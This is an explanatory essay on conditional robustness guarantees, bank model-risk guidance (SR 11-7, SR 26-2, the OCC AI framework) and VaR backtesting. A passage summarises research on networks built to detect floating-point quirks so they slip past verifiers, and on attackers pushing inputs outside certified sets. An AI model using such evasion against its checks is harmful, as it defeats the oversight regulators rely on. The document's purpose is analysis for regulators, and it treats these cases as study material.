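# What conditional robustness guarantees should mean to regulators of AI systems

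## What a conditional robustness guarantee says

A conditional robustness guarantee is a claim that a system will behave acceptably as long as conditions stay within a stated set. A bank makes one when it tells its supervisor that losses will rarely pass a certain level if markets move roughly as they have before. An AI developer makes one when it proves that no small change to a photograph can alter the label given to it by a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Bank supervisors have worked with such claims for decades. AI regulators now receive them too, as mathematical certificates, test results and risk reports, and face the same difficulty, which is that the value of a guarantee depends on its conditions.

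The general form is short. Let U be the uncertainty set, the collection of inputs, disturbances or states of the world that the guarantee covers. Let u be any one member of it, and let P be a property such as "the loan decision stays the same". The guarantee is then:

> For every u in U, property P holds.

Often the evidence comes from a sample, and the claim weakens to:

> With confidence at least 1 − α, property P holds for every u in U.

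α is a small upper limit, perhaps 0.05, on how often the sampling procedure produces a false claim. Randomized smoothing, which certifies an image classifier by collecting its predictions on many noisy copies of a picture, gives guarantees of this weaker kind.

The idea comes from robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics that grew quickly from the late 1990s. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) describes how a decision-maker picks a set of possible values, U, for the unknown quantities and looks for a decision that works for all of them, without needing their probabilities. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) lists among the field's basic assumptions that the decision-maker is fully responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the data fall within U. That is a reasonable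 convention for someone setting up a calculation, but a regulator can't adopt it, because regulators must also consider harm that occurs when the data fall outside U.

### A credit score with two inputs

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on two inputs, with weights 3 and 1:

> score = 3 × (first input) + 1 × (second input)

The lender approves anyone whose score is at or above a threshold, and one applicant scores 0.4 above it. Each of the two recorded inputs may be wrong by up to d in either direction. In the worst case, both errors lower the score, by a total of 3d + d = 4d. If d is at most 0.1, this total is at most 0.4, so no combination of errors can undo the approval. Here U is the set of all pairs of errors no larger than d, P is "the approval stands", and the proof is the arithmetic above.

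If the first input alone is off by 0.15, the score changes by 0.45. If the error raised the score, the applicant's true score is 0.05 below the threshold. The proof is still correct, because it covers only errors up to 0.1.

The certified radius here is the margin divided by the sensitivity, 0.4 / 4. The same calculation works for some neural networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, notes that a linear rule like this one is trivial to certify because a formula gives its distance from the decision boundary. The hard part for a neural network is finding a trustworthy limit on the sensitivity.

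### From the guarantee to a failure rate

A regulator usually wants to know how often the system will fail, and the guarantee alone does not answer that. Call it a failure whenever P does not hold. Every failure happens either inside U or outside it:

> Pr(failure) = Pr(failure and u in U) + Pr(failure and u outside U)

Inside U, a failure is possible only if the guarantee itself is false, which has a chance of at most α. Outside U there is no guarantee, so the safe assumption is that everything fails. This gives:

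> Pr(failure) ≤ α + Pr(u outside U)

The last term is the coverage gap. In the credit example, α is zero because the proof is exact. Suppose every applicant who receives the certificate clears the threshold by at least 0.4, and 8% of them misstate an input by more than 0.1. Then the proof bounds wrongful approvals at 8% rather than zero. The 8% figure has to come from outside the proof, such as from an audit of past applications.

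The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, and probably a loose one. An error of 0.15 in the second input moves the score by only 0.15, and an error that understates the applicant's position does not threaten the approval. *Conformal Robustness Control* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the success rate can exceed the coverage in a portfolio of two assets. A decision based on a set covering 90% of outcomes kept its loss within the stated limit 98% of the time, and a set covering just 56% was enough to keep it there 90% of the time. So a firm may fairly argue that its real failure rate is below the bound, but it then needs evidence about what happens outside U, which the proof does not provide.

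The analysis so far assumes that the coverage gap is a stable frequency, like a rate of typing errors. That assumption fails when someone gains by leaving U. An applicant who knows the weights and whose true score is 0.05 below the threshold can overstate the first input by 0.15, appear 0.4 above the threshold, and get both the loan and the certificate. How many people do this depends on the value of the loan and the odds of getting caught, and last year's 8% is a poor guide to either.

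The contrast is sharper with image classifiers. Brau and colleagues observe that damaging changes to an input take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Random testing can therefore give a coverage gap near zero, while an attacker can push it towards one for any target they choose. The inequality then holds but is useless. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. The useful questions for a regulator are therefore whether anyone can push u out of U and what resources that would take.

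### Four ways to be misled by a valid proof

**Conditions can move outside U without an attacker.** If the lender's confusing new application form raises misstatements from 8% to 15%, the bound rises too, although neither the model nor the proof has changed. U can also leave out relevant changes from the start. As Cullen and colleagues point out, a certificate against small pixel changes is unlikely to cover a rotated image.

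**P is not the property that matters.** The credit certificate shows that the approval is stable, not that the applicant will repay. A lender with badly chosen weights could hold certificates for a whole book of bad loans. Brau and colleagues note that a classifier that is confidently wrong about an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. An input that an attacker has already altered can also be certified. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) states that "a certificate can pass while the task fails" in work on devices that decode signals from the nervous system, where the labels are noisy stand-ins for what the user intends.

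The clearest measurement comes from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87%, meaning that it provably kept the correct label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tried to alter images within this limit so that people would see a different digit. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand, which is no better than chance. The proof still held for the hand-altered images, but the classifier was wrong because it kept its original label when the correct one had changed.

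**The deployed system differs from the one analysed.** Proofs about neural networks usually concern an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers. Real machines round, so their results can depend on the order of operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that with one common number format and rounding rule, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. They built networks that detect such quirks of the host machine and change their behaviour, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to them.

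The certifying software can also be at fault. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) took a digit classifier with no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's sensitivity essentially unchanged. A bug in a published certifier then made it greatly underestimate that sensitivity, and it reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly labelled and robust. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

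Readers can misread statistical confidence. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, such as three possible diagnoses for a photographed rash, that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this probability is an average over repeated draws of the data and the patients, and that applied papers sometimes misdescribe it as the probability for a particular patient. A 90% guarantee can hold even if the sets always contain the right answer for the easy 80% of cases but do so only half the time for the rest. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) starts from this problem, that coverage can be unacceptably poor for individual predictions even when the average holds. The average guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble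 the old ones closely enough that the order of the cases doesn't matter.

Some claims contain two probabilities, and quoting only one makes the system look more reliable than the evidence shows. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) separates the two. The sampled data yield a sound set with probability at least 1 − α, and if they do, the constraint holds with probability at least 1 − ε. If a firm claims 99% reliability with 95% confidence, its evidence bounds the overall chance of failure at about 6%, not 1%.

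The failure inequality can absorb part of this. If there is a chance β that the deployed system differs from the analysed one in some way that matters, the bound becomes:

> Pr(failure) ≤ α + β + Pr(u outside U)

No theorem gives the value of β. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, that much of the doubt comes from limited knowledge, and that confidence in the claim therefore needs formal treatment too. Bank supervisors address the same doubt through validation and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with the standing to get a model changed. The right-hand side of the inequality has no term for a badly chosen P, however, because the inequality counts a case as a failure only when P does not hold.

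### One case, a whole range, or an average

The credit certificate applies to only one applicant. Another applicant who clears the threshold by 0.02 gets a certificate only for errors below 0.005, and one exactly on the threshold gets none. Tobler and colleagues write that "No useful classifier can be robust everywhere". This is because a classifier that approves some applicants and rejects others must have a threshold, and a small error near it can change the decision.

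A guarantee over a whole operating range is much stronger than one for a single case, and it usually requires a change to the system. The lender could send everyone whose score is within 0.2 of the threshold, on either side, to a human loan officer. The scores of automatic approvals and refusals would then differ by more than 0.4, so no two applicants whose inputs differ by 0.1 or less could receive opposite automatic decisions. This holds for every applicant, including future ones. Cullen and colleagues call the single-case form local robustness and the form with a buffer zone global robustness. For a vehicle or an aircraft, the natural range for such a claim is the operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for and its regulator approved it for.

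An average test score is neither of these. A classifier that labels 99% of test images correctly may still mislabel every one of them after some small alteration, because the score only measures performance on the unaltered images. Published figures often combine proofs with averages. Certified accuracy, like the 87% above, is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which it also has a local certificate. Each certificate is a proof, but the 87% is an average over a sample, and a new image needs its own certificate, which may cover only tiny alterations.

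### Choosing the set

A larger U protects against more errors but requires more caution. In the credit example, certifying errors up to 0.2 takes a margin of 0.8, so everyone who clears the threshold by between 0.4 and 0.8 loses the certificate, and perhaps the loan. Bertsimas and colleagues found the same tradeoff with a portfolio of ten stock and bond indices and 300 months of returns. As a rough rule, a larger set of possible returns meant a lower expected return and a smaller chance of loss. When they changed the return data by up to 1%, the chance of loss rose by as much as 5 to 6% for portfolios tuned exactly to the original data, while the results from the most cautious type of set hardly changed.

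Training a neural network for a larger certified radius tends to lower its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Checking robustness can also require a lot of computation. Deciding whether a standard network is robust within a given set is an NP-complete problem, so a method that always gives a definite answer can become too slow to use as the network grows. Faster methods exist, but they sometimes return "unknown".

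The other option is to shrink U by assuming more. If only one of the two credit inputs can be wrong at a time, the score moves by at most 3d, and the same applicant's certificate covers errors up to 0.13. Gorissen and colleagues describe more refined sets based on this principle, which exclude the unlikely case where everything goes wrong at once but still keep the chance of a violation small. The usual formulas for that chance assume that the errors are independent and average to zero. Loan fraud breaks both assumptions, because a dishonest applicant overstates everything. *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) argues that probabilistic guarantees are insufficient where a constraint must never fail, and that the set must then contain every value that can occur.

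A set can also be too large for the property. The digit classifier went wrong because its certified set included images that had been changed into other digits, but a smaller set would have left out some harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure of distance which always ranks same-meaning changes as closer than meaning-changing ones is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. So unless the task has already been solved, somebody has to choose an imperfect U and defend that choice.

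## US guidance on bank models, from 2011 to 2026

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued guidance on validating bank models in May 2000. On April 4, 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve expanded it into a comprehensive method for managing model risk. Bankers usually call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter and looser and does not cover generative or agentic AI. The 2011 text is still better for learning the method because the agencies explained more of their reasons in it.

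### A mortgage model with a stated limit

Suppose a bank wants to forecast how many of its 20,000 mortgages will default in the coming year. Its analysts have eight years of records, during which local unemployment ranged from 4% to 8%, and they fit a straight line:

> default rate (%) = 1.0 + 0.3 × (unemployment rate in % − 4)

At 6% unemployment, the forecast default rate is 1.6%, or 320 defaults. U contains the years with unemployment between 4% and 8%, and P is "the actual default rate comes within 0.3 points of the forecast". The bank has no evidence about years outside U.

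The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) gives two main reasons why such a model can cause harm. First, the model may contain errors. If the records leave out loans that the bank sold before they defaulted, for example, the forecasts will be too low at every level of unemployment. Second, the bank may misuse a model that is sound for its original purpose, by applying the formula to credit cards or by relying on it after unemployment has reached 10%. The agencies pointed out that a bank can misuse a model without deciding to, as market conditions or customer behaviour change.

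An error of the first kind makes the guarantee false inside U, while a rise in unemployment moves the bank outside U. The agencies also wanted model development to begin with a clear statement of purpose, which gives reviewers a chance to notice a badly chosen P. For instance, the number of defaults is a poor guide to losses if the largest loans default most often.

The bank then has to write all this down. The 2011 guidance called for documentation detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. For the mortgage model, one sentence would cover most of what is needed: "Fitted on years with unemployment between 4% and 8%; no evidence outside that range." The bank's list of models should also include any restrictions on use and how long the bank expects each model to remain valid. The agencies suspected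 that developers who know a model well would not see the point of documenting it, so they told banks to give developers incentives to do so.

### Validation in three parts

Validation starts with conceptual soundness, or whether the design suits its purpose. Reviewers examine the data and the reasoning, compare the model with alternatives, change several inputs at once, and try extreme values to find where the model stops working. A reviewer of the mortgage model might enter 10% unemployment and get a forecast that 2.8% of the loans, or 560, will default. Another model, built on records from an earlier recession, forecasts 5%, or 1,000 defaults. A plausible reason for the difference is that house prices often fall when unemployment is high, so borrowers who lose their jobs can't sell for enough to repay the loan. The reviewer can't be sure which forecast is right, but the bank now knows that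 its assumption could make its forecast 440 defaults too low.

The next element, ongoing monitoring, includes the passage most relevant to the coverage gap. If a model works well only for certain inputs or market conditions, the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to watch for times when those limits are "approached or exceeded". The bank could set an alert at 7.5% unemployment to give itself some time to prepare. Monitoring also covers the code, the incoming data, and overrides, which are cases where staff ignore or alter the model's output. If the mortgage team repeatedly raises the forecast by hand and turns out to be right, the formula probably needs replacing.

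The last part is outcomes analysis, which compares forecasts with what happened. Backtesting does this for a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose unemployment stays between 5% and 6% for three years and every forecast is within 0.2 points of the outcome. That is good evidence about the model inside U, but not about how it would perform at 10% unemployment. The agencies recognised this problem and called validation an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic and the data may not reflect stressed conditions. A regulator who receives a record of accurate forecasts should ask what conditions it covers.

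The agencies expected banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate any material change to it. If a bank could not validate a model, for example because it had too little data, it could still use the model, but it had to document the problem, tell the users and senior management, and add other controls. So the 2011 guidance required a bank to find the limits of U and make sure that people with authority knew about them, but not to prove that conditions would stay inside U.

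### Effective challenge and the remedies for a known limit

A reviewer may find the 8% limit without getting anything changed. The agencies' answer was "effective challenge", which in the 2011 text depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus rises with mortgage lending has a reason to pass the model. A reviewer who knows nothing about mortgages may never think of house prices. One who does think of them may report to the head of mortgage lending, who can suppress the finding.

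Influence is the easiest of these for an outsider to check. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested that a bank could demonstrate it with actual cases in which validation led to changes in models or their use, and an examiner can ask for a list of those cases. The agencies had less confidence in challenge from the business staff who use a model, because such staff are less likely to question a result that favours them. For example, the head of mortgage lending will object to an unfavourable forecast of 5% much sooner than to a favourable one of 2.8%.

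The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), lists what senior management can do about a model's known limits. They can adjust the output, restrict the model's use, rely on other models or approaches, or add other controls. When unemployment passes 8%, our bank could raise the formula's forecasts, forbid its use, or switch to the recession model.

Adjusting the output is the simplest remedy, and I suspect the easiest to get wrong.

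If the bank adds a fifth to every forecast as a safety margin, its forecast at 10% unemployment rises from 2.8% to about 3.4%, still far below 5%. The agencies similarly warned that an extreme point on a distribution is not conservative if the distribution is wrong. They wanted banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed, and not to use it as an excuse for not improving a model.

The guidance does not guarantee that a bank will catch a bad model. In 2012, a year after it was issued, JPMorgan suffered losses that involved a newly approved risk model.

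### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of validation and the term "effective challenge". The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in total assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusually many or complex models. The 2011 text applied to all banks that the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their size and their use of models.

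The definition of a model is also narrower. It now covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In 2011 the agencies described user-built spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk. The mortgage formula is one line of arithmetic with a statistical estimate behind it, so a bank could argue either that the guidance applies or that it doesn't.

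The 2026 guidance no longer expects an annual review. Timing now depends on the model's purpose, its method, how often it changes and practical constraints, and an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete. There is a reasonable case for this change. If unemployment goes from 6% to 9% in four months, an annual review may come too late, while a stable model in stable conditions may not need one every year. Tying reviews to the model's assumption would be better than tying them to the calendar. But the agencies also dropped the 2011 passages on testing extreme inputs and on watching for limits that are "approached or exceeded". A bank that follows only the new text could monitor the mortgage model, find that it performs excellently, and not learn about the 8% limit until the year the model fails.

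The Federal Reserve and the other agencies have also stopped asking that documentation let someone unfamiliar with the model understand its limits and key assumptions. They now write that adequate documentation "helps to support effective model risk management", and mention continuity of operations and the tracking of recommendations. This is a loss for supervision, because examiners are usually unfamiliar with the model.

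The 2026 definition of effective challenge calls for objective people with appropriate expertise, sufficient independence, and the standing to bring about change. It keeps competence and influence from the 2011 definition but replaces incentives with independence. In 2011 the agencies wrote that independence was not an end in itself, and valued it because, like pay and corporate culture, it helps to align incentives. An independent reviewer can still have misaligned incentives, as when a consultant from outside the bank hopes for another contract. The 2026 text mentions misaligned incentives outside the definition, as an example of a conflict of interest.

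The 2011 and 2026 texts both tell banks, in nearly the same words, to consider risk across all their models, including reliance on common assumptions. Suppose, for example, that a bank's mortgage forecast, loan-loss reserves and capital plan each rest on a separate model, and each model has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, all three models fail together about once in 8,000 years. If all three assume that unemployment stays below 8%, and it rises above that in 5% of years, they fail together once in 20 years, a difference that validating each model on its own would not reveal.

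The change to enforcement may have the widest effect. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", citing their general rules on guidance. They add in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that the bank never recorded its 8% limit therefore cannot object merely because the guidance recommends recording it. The examiner would have to argue that the omission made the bank's practices unsafe, which is hard to do while unemployment is at 5% and the forecasts are accurate.

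The United Kingdom's rule, SS1/23, puts more weight on duties. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) summarises its five principles. Banks must keep an inventory of all their models, hold the board accountable for them, and develop them to high standards. An independent validation function must provide ongoing effective challenge, and models must operate under controls such as monitoring, restrictions on use and escalation. The US agencies, by contrast, now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank organises its risk management.

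### AI and the examiners' framework

The AI exclusion in SR 26-2 covers generative and agentic systems, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving", and is narrower than some of its critics suggest. The guidance still covers a neural network that only scores credit applicants. If the bank replaces that network with an agent that collects documents, questions the applicant and makes the decision, the guidance no longer applies, and the agencies leave the bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management.

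The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said that a request for information on banks' use of AI would follow "in the near future". Such a request asks the public for evidence and views, and may come before new guidance. In June, Quartz (2026) still described the request as planned, and there is no public sign that the agencies have issued it since.

Critics objected quickly. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) complained that the agencies had excluded AI just as banks were building it into lending, trading and risk management. A commentary in American Banker, a trade publication, noted more practically that examiners will still ask banks how they test generative and agentic AI and who challenges it, so banks need answers even though they are free to choose them.

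The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has moved to fill this gap by publishing questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

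On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), which introduces a framework for its examiners to evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. The OCC follows a recent executive order in using "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law has called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and not for machines that outperform humans.

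The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. This is a sensible correction to the model guidance, whose definition of a model would exclude the simple agent.

The part closest to a stated uncertainty set concerns permitted use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, before deployment and again after any material change, a bank may document what a system is and is not for, who may use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a human must review or suspend it. For a mortgage agent, the document might allow it to approve standard loans up to $400,000, forbid it to change a customer's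 income record, and require it to send every self-employed applicant to a loan officer. The bank can enforce these limits in software, whereas it cannot limit the unemployment rate. The limits restrict what the agent does but do not show that it will judge a standard loan correctly.

That evidence has to come from testing and challenge. According to the law firm's summary, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how much the use matters, and monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance. The OCC lists independent challenge and internal audit among the sources of evidence that controls keep working, and suggests more independent validation where the consequences are greater.

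Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably read it closely anyway, because it contains the questions their examiners may ask.

### How far the method transfers to AI

Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, argues that examiners already have tools for making sure AI systems operate safely, despite the gap in the guidance (Harker, 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). Much of the 2011 method does seem independent of the technology. A bank can state an AI system's purpose, record its known limits, restrict its use and give a qualified critic the power to stop it, even if no one understands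 how the system works internally. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, adds that banks must confront the risks of AI even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance.

Di Francesco and colleagues offer a more detailed case from engineering. British safety regulation requires firms to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", the ALARP of their title, which means until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. The researchers apply this test to the choice of a model. They define model risk as an expected cost:

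> model risk = sum of Pr(scenario) × Pr(output in that scenario) × cost of the result

The sum runs over all scenarios and all outputs. The example is a neural network used to find defects in X-ray images of welds. In a test on 246 images, it labelled 62 of the 64 cracked welds as cracked and the other two as sound. The researchers compared human inspection of every image, at £350 per image, with full automation and with a hybrid in which a human checks only the images the network flags for the most serious defects.

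By their figures, an unrepaired crack costs about £49,000 on average, and the chance of missing one is about 4%, allowing for the small number of test images. Compared with inspecting everything by hand, the hybrid saves about £306 on each sound weld and loses about £2,090 on each cracked one. If cracks are the only defect, the hybrid is therefore better only when more than 87.2% of welds are sound.

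That threshold is a condition a regulator can read and monitor. A less careful welding crew could push the share of sound welds below it without any change to the network, and Di Francesco and colleagues warn that such drift can invalidate the original assessment. The example also assumes that human inspectors never make mistakes, which is unrealistic and favours inspection by hand. The example is convincing for a system with four possible outputs and known costs. An agent that can write to customers, search files and move money has no such short list of outcomes, so the calculation is much harder.

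The main objection to the 2011 approach, as *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) argues, is that it largely takes for granted that a validated model will behave consistently until its next review. Systems that retrain themselves in use are designed to change, which breaks this assumption. The 2011 guidance already required validation of material changes, but a system that changes every month would need validation every month, and few banks have the staff for that.

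The same paper describes a second difficulty, with vendors. In its hypothetical example, a hedge fund trades on news, using another company's model to turn articles into numbers. The vendor upgrades the model, and the fund's returns shift without setting off any alerts, because no individual component has broken. The fund cannot inspect the vendor's model to find out why. The Federal Reserve and OCC anticipated part of this problem in 2011, when they told banks to demand test results and a statement of limitations from vendors, to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models when the code was unavailable, and to track the product's performance on the bank's own cases. A bank can use these measures to detect that something has changed, but it is left with a weaker understanding of why the model works and where it will stop working.

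Aldridge and Krawciw propose a monitor that needs less access. It uses a strategy's observed costs and decisions to calculate an upper limit on its regret, which is roughly how much it loses by deciding with imperfect information. A firm that can also rerun the decision step on past or altered data can calculate the regret exactly without seeing the model's weights. So far they have demonstrated the monitor only on synthetic data. Some of their evidence that firms are unprepared comes from a self-selected LinkedIn poll, which found that 88% of finance professionals have no working governance framework for agentic AI. Firmer evidence comes from regulatory filings, in which 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it.

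### Using AI to validate models

If models change faster than people can review them, banks may also use AI to do the reviewing. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) tested ways of measuring whether an AI validator adds anything. The experiment planted five faults across six versions of an invented credit scorecard, which approves applicants who score at least 550. An ordinary automated workflow without AI already reported three of the five faults.

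One of those three was a wrong weight, which raised a score from 536 to 561 and changed a refusal to an approval. Another affected applicants who were using exactly 80% of their available credit. It understated their chance of default by 4.6 percentage points, but they stayed below the threshold, so a check of only the final decisions would have missed it. The two faults the workflow did not report needed more judgment. In one, the developer described the forecasts as acceptable although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults against an expected 20. In the other, a study of applicants' districts lacked evidence on how the variable affected different groups.

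No AI agent took part. Ahmadi Achachlouei instead wrote five scripted reviewers, one ideal and four flawed in known ways, to see whether the scoring could tell them apart. Simple scoring could not. All four flawed reviewers got 4 of 6 cases right and found 3 of 5 faults, and those were the three that the workflow had already reported. A stricter method, which gave credit for detection only beyond the workflow's own findings and counted false alarms, separated them:

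| Scripted reviewer | New faults found | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2 of 2 | No false alarms |
| Repeats the workflow's report | 0 of 2 | No false alarms |
| Escalates every case | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Flags harmless differences | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms in 14 chances |
| Believes the developer | 0 of 2 | Accepts 3 of 3 false statements |

Earlier versions of the evaluation had passed all their own checks, 62 of 62 in one case, despite defects that made the results misleading. One version checked only the format of a reviewer's written findings, not whether they were correct. This gives regulators a reason to ask who checked the evaluation as well as who checked the model.

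The next step is a pilot with a real AI agent, on 12 independently written families of cases. Ahmadi Achachlouei is clear about how little a good result could prove. If an agent makes no serious error in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is:

> 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 12 trials the limit is about 22%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 trials without an error. The calculation also assumes that every trial tests the same agent, so if a vendor updates its model halfway through, the bank has two smaller samples.

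## Bank capital models and the backtesting penalty

Under the guidance on model risk, banks should compare forecasts with outcomes, but the guidance sets no fixed penalty for a bad result, while the rules on capital for trading do set one. Capital is the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks use their own models to work out how much capital they need for trading. If losses exceed the model's forecast too often, the bank must hold more capital.

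The forecast is value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small, stated probability over a stated period. A bank whose 99% one-day VaR is $10 million expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. Supervisors call such a day an exception.

### What a 99% one-day figure assumes

Most large banks calculate VaR by some form of historical simulation, according to *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2019). A bank takes the positions it holds at the close of business and works out what they would have gained or lost under the market moves of each of the past 500 trading days. The fifth-worst of the 500 results, say a loss of $10 million, is roughly tomorrow's 99% VaR.

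This assumes that tomorrow's market moves come from the same distribution as those of the past 500 days, so after two quiet years the figure will be low whatever is about to happen. It assumes that the bank keeps the same positions until the next close, although its traders buy and sell all day. It also assumes that the bank has included every market price that matters, sometimes several thousand, and values complicated contracts correctly.

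In the notation used earlier, U contains the days that meet these conditions, and P is "the loss is no larger than the VaR". P fails on up to 1% of days even when every condition holds, so:

> Pr(exception) ≤ 0.01 + Pr(day outside U)

VaR puts no limit on the size of an exception. The four worst days could have brought losses of $11 million each or $400 million each, and the VaR would be $10 million either way.

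### The bargain of 1996

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up in 1975, writes capital standards that national regulators turn into rules. In April 1993 it proposed a standard formula for trading risk. Many banks replied that their own models were far more accurate and that running two systems would be costly. The committee studied those models in 1994 and found the results reassuring enough to propose letting banks use them.

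The final rules appeared in January 1996. As the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) explains, a bank that used its own model would hold:

> capital = the larger of yesterday's VaR and 3 × (average VaR over the past 60 business days)

Banks calculate VaR here at 99% confidence over ten days, using at least one year of data. The Committee let them estimate the ten-day figure by multiplying a one-day figure by the square root of ten, which is accurate only if daily moves are independent and equally volatile. A bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million has a ten-day VaR of about $31.6 million and needs about $95 million of capital.

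Banks objected to the factor of 3, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no factor. The Committee replied that the models' assumptions fail in several ways. Extreme moves happen more often than a bell curve implies, volatility and correlations can change abruptly, and models miss trading within the day and exceptional events. Many also use simplified formulas for options. The factor therefore requires banks to hold extra capital for risks their models miss. Nobody could measure the size of that gap, and the Committee set the factor by judgement.

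### The traffic-light test

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) requires the bank to count its exceptions every quarter over the most recent 250 trading days, using one-day VaR. The count puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone and sets the multiplier that replaces the 3 in the formula.

The chance of any given count follows from the binomial distribution. If each day has an independent chance p of being an exception, then:

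> Pr(k exceptions) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model, p is 0.01, and adding up the terms for zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%. A correct model therefore has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions, which would put it outside the green zone. If p is 0.02, the same sum is 43.9%, so a model with twice the correct rate of exceptions still stays in the green zone almost half the time.

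| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance of at least this many if p = 1% | Chance of at least this many if p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% | 56.1% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% | 38.4% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% | 23.6% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 6.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

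The Basel Committee wrote that accepting results in the green zone carries only a small chance of passing an inaccurate model. This is true of very inaccurate models, since one with a true exception rate of 4% reaches the green zone only 2.7% of the time. But the statement clearly understates the chance of passing a model with a true rate of 2%.

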